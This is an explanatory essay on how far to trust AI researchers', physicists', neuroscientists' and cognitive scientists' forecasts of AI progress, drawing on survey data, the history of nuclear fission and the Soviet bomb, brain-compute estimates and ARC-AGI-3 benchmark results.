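The curve also assumes that the event will eventually happen. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) note in *Forecasting AI Progress* that this is not strictly true, since a respondent may think there is some chance it never will. Doubts about feasibility then appear in the results as later dates. A survey that asked first whether the event was possible, and then when it would happen, would separate the two judgments.

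### How much the wording of a question moves the date

AI Impacts also varied the form of its timing questions. Half the respondents, chosen at random, gave the number of years until they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would have happened by fixed dates. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) among respondents who gave years and 34 years away (2057) among those who gave probabilities. Grace and her colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the two equally to get the published estimate of 2047.

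Zhang and her colleagues found much the same in a survey they ran mainly in 2019. Researchers asked for a year gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for a probability. When the team tried to predict each researcher's date from personal background and features of the survey, only the form of the question made a significant difference.

Researchers' forecasts can also be insensitive to what a question asks. The 2016 survey asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang and her colleagues set a lower bar, machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. This should have produced an earlier date, but the result was 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 survey analysed the same way. Yet researchers give widely separated dates when a single survey asks about different levels. *Forecasting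 Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median answers gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years. One plausible explanation is that people who see only one definition answer a vaguer question about "human-level AI", and pay attention to the percentage only when they can compare it with another.

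Forecasts for specific tasks have been steadier. Between 2022 and 2023, researchers' expected date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, and their date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. For 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, the average change was one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. This is partly because researchers already expected most of those tasks within ten years, which left less room for the dates to move. Forecasts for a single task can still change a lot. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they expected it by 2034.

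### Where researchers have been too slow

Forecasts of benchmark results can be checked quickly, unlike forecasts for 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of its monthly panel from late 2025. Panelists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

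That forecast was far off, but the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment published with the post. When the question went out, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The median forecast of 14% was roughly two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the experts were off by about three. If they had pooled the existing models' results, they might have started from 20% instead of 7%.

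The stronger evidence is that the forecasters keep making errors in the same direction. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long passages. AI researchers are only part of the panel, so they aren't solely responsible for the programming forecast. But these questions ask only when AI will reach a capability, not how adoption or law will affect its use, and researchers ought to be at their best on such questions.

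Experts' past underestimates of AI test scores justify some scepticism when a researcher says that a particular score is five years away, especially if the best systems already succeed on different parts of the test. They don't justify moving every long-range date earlier, because experts who underestimate test scores can still be right, or even too optimistic, about when AI will be able to do the work of surgeons and electricians.

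### What to ask a researcher

AI researchers can say whether any system has done a task, under what conditions, and whether the result would probably hold with real customers and messy data. They can explain why current systems fail and whether more compute would probably fix the failure. They can also distinguish a proven limit from a method that hasn't worked so far. A good question to ask them, taken from Grace and her colleagues' definition, is whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to.

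A researcher shouldn't be the only person asked when AI will do most paid work, or even when the time horizon will reach a month. Grace and her colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". For the time horizon, it would be better to ask the researcher what length of task would be enough and what could change the trend, and to ask a specialist in chips and data centres how fast compute will grow. The researcher can then give conditional forecasts, such as one date if compute keeps growing as it has and another if it grows half as fast.

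Asking a researcher a timing question in two ways takes little effort. The interviewer can ask for the year by which she thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and later for the probability that it will have happened by that year. If she answers 2035 and then 25%, she doesn't have a settled view, and the client should find that out before using either number in a plan.

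## What nuclear physicists got right and wrong, 1933–1949

People who argue that experts can't foresee new technology often cite nuclear energy. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction unlikely, less than four years before he built one. Both men were judging feasibility. After the war, American generals, physicists and intelligence analysts had to judge timing, namely when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and nearly all of them named too late a date.

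### What Rutherford said in 1933

Rutherford spoke to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei in his Cambridge laboratory by firing protons at them, and newspapers had promised boundless energy. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used nearly six million times as much energy as it released.

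Reports of the speech disagree about how firmly Rutherford ruled out atomic power. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post, quotes the next day's *Times*, which reported him as saying that anyone looking for power from the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version that applies only "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable printed in New Zealand two days after the speech, doesn't include that qualification. A biography of Rutherford has him saying that physicists were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

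The limited forecast was correct, since nobody has built a power station that works by firing protons at lithium. The forecast that included "ever" was wrong, although no reactor generated electricity until 1951.

It is also unclear what Rutherford believed. Backreaction reports the historian John Jenkin's view that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and deliberately played down atomic energy to postpone it. Some of what Badash and colleagues report fits this. Around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that work on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said in a lecture that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities. However, apparently around 1919, he had told a friend privately that if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would have happened long ago on a planet this old. That sounds like honest disbelief, though he said it before the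 neutron was discovered in 1932. Badash and colleagues think he probably made the "moonshine" remark out of irritation with wild speculation.

### Szilard's idea and the missing number

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls thinking about it as he walked through the city, and realising at a traffic light that an element that absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them as they repel protons. If each absorbed neutron freed two more, the reaction would continue without anyone having to fire millions of particles for every hit.

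Szilard didn't know of any such element. He suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong and made beryllium look unstable. Later he tested indium, which didn't work either. He had assigned a secret patent on the idea to the British Admiralty, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote asking to withdraw it because he couldn't make the process work. That month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two. Szilard heard the news in January and telegraphed the Admiralty to reinstate the patent.

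The historian who writes the blog Nuclear Secrecy concluded that Szilard's patent describes neither a bomb nor really a reactor. Much of it depends on clusters of neutrons that nobody had shown to exist. The historian thinks it was reasonable to dismiss the scheme in 1934, although it left Szilard unusually well prepared when fission was discovered. A reader replied that the clusters were respectable speculation at the time, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920.

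Other physicists were divided. Badash and colleagues report that Ernest Lawrence, who built particle accelerators in California, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship", while Niels Bohr said in 1936 that practical nuclear energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned. The Soviet theorist Lev Landau gave the most useful answer in 1934, because he identified a discovery that would change his view. Asked whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it appeared to be for reactions started by charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set".

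Fission was a reaction that neutrons start. Whether it released enough further neutrons was still unknown, and a chain reaction depends on that number:

growth per generation = neutrons released per neutron absorbed × share of those neutrons that the uranium absorbs in turn

Whether a chain reaction grows depends on the number of neutrons uranium releases for each one it absorbs, multiplied by the share of those neutrons that uranium absorbs in turn. If the result is below 1, the reaction dies out. If it is 2, one neutron becomes about a thousand after ten generations and about a million after twenty. The share can't exceed 100%, so if uranium released less than one neutron for each one it absorbed, no reactor design could work. If it released two, engineers would need to get just over half of them back into the uranium. A physicist recalled in an interview recorded by Web of Stories that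 at the end of January 1939 nobody knew whether uranium released extra neutrons at all.

### Fermi's 10%

Fermi, who had recently moved from Rome to Columbia University in New York, gave his estimate at about the same time. Szilard had asked Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, to tell him that fission might make a bomb possible and that physicists should keep quiet about it. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that he would not call a 10% risk of dying from pneumonia remote.

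A small experiment settled the matter. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor, rented a gram of radium and had a block of beryllium sent from England. Radium inside beryllium gives off slow neutrons, so any fast neutrons from the uranium had to come from fission. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn saw fast neutrons in a single afternoon. Fermi's experiment, which had a different design, also showed neutrons once he borrowed Szilard's source. A team in Paris published the same finding on 18 March. According to a history page from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's archive of scientific reports, these experiments found that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed.

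A working reactor still took more than three years. Fermi and Szilard planned to use water to slow the neutrons, until their colleague George Placzek pointed out that water absorbed too many of them, and Szilard turned to graphite. The first reactor ran in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

A 10% forecast of something that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is very poor, but one forecast can't show whether Fermi was well calibrated. The 10% figure comes from Szilard, who was arguing with Fermi and recorded his memories some twenty years later. Szilard also says Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already talked about it at a meeting in Washington. So Fermi took the idea seriously enough to test it. They disagreed more about what to do in the meantime, since Fermi thought prudence meant playing down the possibility and Szilard thought it meant preparing for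 it.

### Do these cases count against experts?

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay on why there may be no clear warning before artificial general intelligence both cite Rutherford, Fermi and the Wright brothers to argue that confident dismissals by leading scientists deserve little trust. Michael Aird, a researcher who accepts much of their conclusion, argued that the cases are less clear-cut than Ord and Yudkowsky suggest.

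Ord writes that Szilard had his idea the morning after Rutherford's speech, which makes the refutation sound like a coincidence, but Aird pointed out that the speech prompted the idea. One reader replied that this makes technology look even harder to predict, because Rutherford could hardly have known that his dismissal would have that effect, and Aird accepted that the point had some force. The overnight version is also misleading because Szilard spent the next five years failing to find an element that worked, and Rutherford was refuted by fission, which others discovered.

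Aird argued that Fermi's failure was partly one of communication, because most people would take "remote possibility" to mean far less than the 10% he had in mind. Fermi may have been well calibrated, and this may have been the one time in ten. Critics answered that the word "remote" misleads listeners either way, and that the exact figure matters less than the fact that Fermi, four years before his reactor ran, lacked most of the information he needed. Both points seem right. Asking for a number, as Rabi did, immediately clears up what "remote" means, but only an experiment could supply the missing information.

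*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a newer version of the argument. It asks what physical argument Fermi had for his 10% estimate. Some of his defenders have suggested that the Earth would already have exploded if such cascades were possible, which is close to what Rutherford told his friend. The page replies that people can always find arguments that sound this good against things that turn out to be true, and that engineers can arrange atoms in ways nature doesn't. This is a good reply to the argument about the Earth, but it doesn't show that 10% was unreasonable before anyone had counted the neutrons. The page also says that Fermi lost the argument over whether to publish, but by Szilard's account Fermi won, and both of their papers appeared that April.

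Aird's most important objection is about how people choose the examples. Someone looking for famous scientists who were wrong would find a few whether scientists are wrong 1% or 99% of the time. One reply was that if nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are both among the hundred most important inventions, at least 2% of important inventions have taken nearly everyone by surprise. This shows such surprises happen, but it doesn't give an error rate for experts, because nobody has counted the correct dismissals.

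The history by Badash and colleagues also includes errors of excessive optimism. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps, and within a few years newspapers claimed that an ounce of it could drive a car around the world. Someone could cite these examples to argue that experts and reporters are too optimistic about new technology.

### When would the Soviet Union have a bomb?

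By August 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb could be built, so the only question about the Soviet Union was when it would build one. In the Franck Report of June 1945, some of the American project's scientists had already predicted an arms race. The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that any estimate of the date combined a judgment of how hard a bomb was to make with a judgment of how capable the Soviets were.

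He collects most of the estimates below. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had worked on it. Arthur Compton had directed its Chicago laboratory, and J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed its Los Alamos laboratory. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

| Date | Forecaster | Estimate | Date implied | How late |
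|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 | 3 to 6 years |
| 9 October 1945 | Groves, to the House | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort | 1950–65 | 1 to 16 years |
| 18 October 1945 | Szilard, to the House | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 | 2 years |
| 29 November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 | 11 to 16 years |
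| March 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | About 5 years | 1951 | 1½ years |
| 14 April 1948 | Oppenheimer | Not "for a long time to come" | None | Can't be scored |
| 1 May 1948 | Compton | At least 4 years, perhaps not before 1970 | 1952 or later | Nearly 3 years or more |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 | 1950–53 | 10 months to nearly 4 years |

Hardly anyone predicted the Soviet bomb too early. Senator Arthur Vandenberg guessed "perhaps two years" in December 1945, which was about 20 months too early, but by the following April he was saying no more than five years.

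### Secret knowledge and worse estimates

Gordin finds that people with more access to secret information tended to give longer estimates of how long the Soviets would take to build a bomb, and that the shorter estimates of less informed people were closer. Groves, who knew more than anyone, knew that an organisation he controlled had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. He also had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and he thought the real difficulty of the bomb lay in the factories and logistics, his own speciality.

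Groves was right about the obstacles that slowed the Soviet project most, which were the uranium shortage, ruined industry and civilian needs. According to Gordin, he misjudged Stalin's ability to force the whole economy towards the bomb anyway, by neglecting an impoverished population, searching Central Asia for uranium and taking factories from Central and Eastern Europe. The physicists came closer partly because they based their estimates on the physics, the one thing state terror couldn't speed up, so their better dates don't show that they understood the Soviet Union better than Groves did.

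In his October testimony, Groves said the time would depend on how "all-out" the effort was, and the short end of his range, October 1950, was only about 14 months late. So one of his mistakes was misjudging how all-out the effort would be, a political question on which an engineer has no special authority. His November estimate can't be defended this way, because the Soviets did work in secrecy and still needed less than four years from that date.

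The link between secrecy and error rests on a handful of people, and insiders are hard to separate from outsiders. Bethe had worked at Los Alamos and still said five years. Gordin places the CIA's analysts outside the inner circle, and their most probable date was four years off. But many of them had come from the Manhattan Project's own intelligence section, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

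Steury, a CIA historian, says the agency's estimates became "more precise but less accurate". In October 1946 it gave a range of 1950 to 1953, and by July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most probable date. In June 1947 its analysts judged that the Soviets had at best a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months after that, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and called the result, January 1950, the "absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested a bomb four months before that date. They had advantages the Americans had lacked, including German scientists, spies inside the Manhattan Project and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Burr (2009), introducing a collection of declassified documents on the test, says that spying saved them a year or two. Without it, they might have tested in 1950 or 1951, about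 when Szilard, Bethe and Seitz expected.

The CIA also had evidence that should have changed its estimate. A source at a chemical works in eastern Germany reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of metal. Analysts discounted the report because it didn't fit their figures for Soviet uranium reserves, which came from prewar geological surveys. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memo to President Truman, the CIA admitted that its reserve figures had been too low. It raised the number of bombs it expected by 1955 but kept the same date for the first one.

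Houghton's *The Principal Uncertainty* (2013) puts more of the blame on organisation. The United States dismantled much of its atomic intelligence service after the war, and analysts fell back on American and German experience because they had so little information from the Soviet Union. Houghton contrasts this with 1944, when Groves's own intelligence team, which had gathered evidence on the German programme itself, correctly concluded that Germany would not have a bomb before the war ended. This suggests that insiders' secret knowledge can be very valuable for forecasting a rival's progress when it concerns the rival's project, but helps little when it concerns only their own.

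### Five years until what?

Gordin calls the other failure the problem of specification. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to make one, running a reactor, producing fuel, testing a device, holding a stockpile or being able to strike the United States, and most forecasters didn't say which they meant. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so the predicted date kept getting later. Because so many people gave the same number, they seemed to agree, but their reasons were different and sometimes contradictory.

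It was also unclear when Bethe and Seitz's five years began. Time's *Striking Twelve*, published just after Truman announced the Soviet test, called their forecast "remarkably accurate" because it counted from Hiroshima in August 1945, which put the forecast off by less than a year. Gordin counts from their March 1946 article, which puts it off by a year and a half.

Officials used the same looseness to defend themselves. When Congress questioned the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, in October 1949, he said that the estimate had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date his agency had thought remotely possible, and a senator replied by reading out the most probable date, mid-1953. The memo to Truman had specified the first bomb, so the agency can't defend 1953 as an estimate of when the Soviet Union would begin producing bombs in quantity, though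 it would have been a reasonable one. Burr notes that such production began only that year.

### What carries over to AI

Both cases suggest questions to ask an expert. If the expert says something can't be done, the questioner should ask whether that means with present methods or with any method, what finding would change the answer, and how much an experiment to look for it would cost. The 1939 experiment cost $2,000 and took an afternoon. If the expert gives a date, the questioner should ask what event it refers to, when the forecast period began, and how much effort the forecast assumes.

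Neither case can show how often AI researchers are wrong or in which direction. Fermi's doubts depended largely on one unmeasured number, but nobody has identified a single measurement that would settle whether general AI is feasible. Gordin says the Soviet forecast was far easier than forecasting general AI, because the Americans were watching one country build one device whose workings they already knew.

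Groves is an even weaker comparison for employees of an AI company who forecast its next model, because he was estimating how fast a rival would repeat something he had already done. The employees know their company's unreleased results and budget, which could make their forecasts better than an outsider's. Groves's record is more relevant when they estimate how far behind a competitor is, especially a foreign one whose government may decide to spend as much as necessary.

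## Asking cognitive scientists and neuroscientists about general AI capability

Psychologists and neuroscientists study the only general intelligence that everyone agrees exists. They can help forecasters by pointing to the brain as proof that such intelligence is possible, estimating how much compute it needs, and listing abilities that machines lack.

The proof is the least useful of these. The brain shows that an object of about 1.5 kilograms can learn law, cookery and chess. Extending this to digital computers means assuming that thinking is a kind of computation, which many people in these fields accept but nobody has proved. Even then, brains came from evolution and years of growing up, so we can learn little from their existence about whether today's training methods will work, and nothing about when machines might become generally intelligent. The proof is a good answer to someone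 who says no machine could ever be generally intelligent, but hardly any of the researchers in the Cybernews poll took that view.

### How much compute the brain needs

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is a long and careful attempt at the estimate, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith trained in philosophy and consulted more than 30 experts. He measured compute in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication.

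He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which asks how much arithmetic it would take to model the brain's signalling closely enough to perform the same tasks. Neurons send electrical pulses, called spikes, to one another through junctions called synapses. The sum is

neurons × synapses per neuron × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse

Low end: 10¹¹ × 10³ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³  
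High end: 10¹¹ × 10⁴ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷

The top of the range is 10,000 times the bottom because the estimate multiplies three uncertain numbers. The last one contributes the most, a factor of 100.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from a part that computers can already partly imitate, such as the retina. He trusts this method less because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain. A third method uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting bits into FLOP takes further assumptions, and Carlsmith doesn't think the method is airtight. He only briefly discusses a fourth method, based on how much information moves around the brain.

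He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10²¹.

The experts disagree mainly about how much of a neuron's chemistry matters. Some start from simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others want evidence that a simplification is safe before they leave anything out. Neuroscientists can't yet settle this. They have had a wiring map of the 302 neurons in the nematode worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Even perfect data might not be enough, because two researchers applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple computer chip and found that the methods didn't reveal how it processes information. Carlsmith also suspects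 that the way he found his experts favoured people who believe in lower estimates of how much computation the brain does.

The estimate is better evidence about feasibility than about timing. In 2020 a chip costing about $10,000 ran at about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a Japanese supercomputer costing about $1 billion ran at 4 × 10¹⁷. If Carlsmith is roughly right, the hardware to run a brain-like system already existed, and anyone who thinks such a system needs impossibly large computers would have to show what is wrong with his estimate. But nobody had the software, which for modern AI means a trained model, and training a model takes far more compute than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ it needs to label a picture.

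Earlier forecasters did turn brain estimates into dates. Dettmers (2015) recounts that the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected computers to match the brain's power by 2020 and human-level AI to follow by 2030. The ten-year gap is a guess about software, and neuroscientists have no special expertise in software. The wide range of brain estimates is also a problem. It spans a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so if affordable compute doubled every two years, the two ends would give dates about 27 years apart. Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague, built a timeline model that combines his estimates with assumptions about training.

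### Abilities that machines were supposed to lack

Lake, Ullman and colleagues gave the best-known list of what machines would need to learn and think like people in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016; journal version 2017). They argued for causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and of people's minds, and the ability to build new ideas out of old ones and to learn how to learn. One of their examples was an AI that had played each of a set of Atari video games for about 924 hours, compared with about two hours of practice for the human player.

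The list in "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" was a good description of what AI lacked in 2016. As a forecast, it has no date. The paper's main claim, that truly human-like machines would have to go "beyond current engineering trends", is difficult to check because engineers have since changed how they train AI several times. If a machine now builds causal models, Lake and his colleagues could say that these were the changes they had called for.

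In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Kolokolova, Rich and colleagues (2024) made a much stronger claim. They say they have proved that creating human-like cognition by learning from examples is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could keep up. In their setup, an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and she wants a program that imitates them even slightly better than guessing. They argue that a fast method of finding such a program would also solve another problem that computer scientists consider intractable, so no fast method exists.

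Guerzhoy (2024) objects in a published reply, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the examples a system learns from. No fast method can learn from every conceivable set of examples, but engineers only need one that works on human behaviour, which may have a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. He argues that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and accounting for the fact that any particular learning system finds some patterns more easily than others. This is a strong objection, and Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same weakness.

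The theorem also doesn't specify a date or problem size at which learning must fail. Van Rooij and her colleagues call any system built in the short run a "decoy" at best, so a high test score wouldn't change their minds. Their claim is therefore of little use to a forecaster, even if it is true.

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who left Meta to found the company AMI, draws on child development to argue against large language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still calling them a dead end and proposing "world models" instead. A Vietnamese news report, *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*, gives his arithmetic. A language model might train on 20 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second, or about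 115 terabytes in total. By this estimate, the child has taken in more data than the model without reading anything.

That is a reasonable case for training on more than text. But bytes are a poor measure of what someone can learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and children born blind also grow up generally intelligent. LeCun didn't specify a task or a year in this argument. He was more specific in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023 ordinary chatbots answered such questions correctly.

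The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives this some support. Their program, which uses only symbols, scored 13% on one set of abstract puzzles. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's competition, it scored 31.5% on the contest leaderboard, compared with about 24% for the neural system alone. However, any two solvers that succeed on different puzzles will do better together, whatever their design.

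Unlike the others, Marcus has also made a public bet. At the end of 2024 he wagered with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game within hours, and one of them resembles a test that AI companies now take very seriously. Because the bet has a deadline, a task list and judges, his forecast can be proved wrong.

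### ARC-AGI-3: from 0.50% to 62.7%

The test is based on a theory by the AI researcher François Chollet, who holds that intelligence is how efficiently a person or machine acquires new skills. A chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled without being intelligent in this sense. His first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most systems scored below 20% until 2024.

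The latest version is a set of small video games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, explains that the player has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The games use no words or numbers and rely only on basic notions such as objects, gravity and things that act on purpose, which are close to some of the items on Lake's list. The score depends on the number of moves:

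score for a level = (moves a typical successful person needed ÷ moves the AI needed)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25% on the level, and later levels count for more. In a five-level game, finishing only the easy first level as efficiently as a person earns 6.7%. The best score at launch was far below that, so the leading systems rarely got past the start.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score on the semi-private games |
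|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that passes information between the game and the model. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model and shows the model only its recent history and the notes it chose to write. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this harness deleted its model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning, and summarising old history instead of deleting it, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the easier public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI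 claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings available to every customer are fair but software built for the test is not.

The Provider Adapter uses those settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort on the standard harness. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores come from different harnesses. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months is a fairer measure of progress. The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% shows how much the score depends on whether a model can retain its own reasoning.

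Neither number is easy to compare with human performance. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the 100% figure still doesn't measure how well a typical person does.

How efficient Astra looks compared with people depends on which resource one counts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that through the adapter Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96% of levels. But the standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while human testers earned about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The scoring doesn't count computation or what the model learned in training. If OpenAI trained Astra on thousands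 of similar games, it may have learned this kind of game rather than how to learn. ARC Prize believes something like that happened with its two earlier tests, and one can't tell from the scores whether it happened again.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings. It also admits that before the launch, its staff wrongly expected that even an AI that solved the games would need many more moves than a person. They had designed a good test of the difference between human and machine learning, but they were wrong about how long the difference would last.

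According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Chollet once said on a podcast that language models are a dead end for AGI. His foundation now distinguishes plain language models, which still do badly on the 2019 puzzles, from the "reasoning models" that developers build on top of them. Marcus could make a similar distinction, since Astra wrote itself notes in a compact algebra it invented. One could take this as evidence that the neural network needed symbols, or that it could come up with them without help. Before using a claim about what "language models" can't do, a forecaster has to find out which systems it covers.

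### Measuring abilities one at a time

Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists are at their best defining and measuring abilities. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides that into abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built from decades of test results and that underlies most modern IQ tests. Averaged across ten abilities, GPT-4 scored about 27% and GPT-5 just under 60%.

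The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored well on knowledge, reading and mathematics, but zero on storing new long-term memories. That was a useful diagnosis, because nearly a year later OpenAI traced much of its low ARC-AGI-3 score to a harness that made the model forget.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that an ordinary average can hide such a gap. A system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth averages 90%, even if the tenth is the ability to form memories, without which a person couldn't live alone. The paper proposes a family of averages in which low scores pull the result down more. One of them averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, which gives this system 81%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, gives it 0%. Psychologists can't determine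 which average is right from psychology alone.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the deeper problem that a test which measures memory or reasoning in people may measure something else in a machine. It also notes that Hendrycks's definition leaves out the ability to act independently, and that the theory behind the definition predates the AI debate, although its tests and weights were chosen during that debate.

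Forecasts that extend the score in a straight line are also unreliable, because the theory gives no reason to think the missing points for memory are as easy to gain as the earlier points for general knowledge. GPT-4 and GPT-5 came out 29 months apart and differ by about 30 points, so such a forecast would reach 100% around the start of 2029.

### What to ask

A neuroscientist can estimate how much compute would probably be enough to run a brain-like system, but she shouldn't be asked when general AI will arrive. Her estimate may depend mostly on whether she assumes that simple models of neurons are adequate until someone shows otherwise, or inadequate until someone shows otherwise, so it helps to ask her which.

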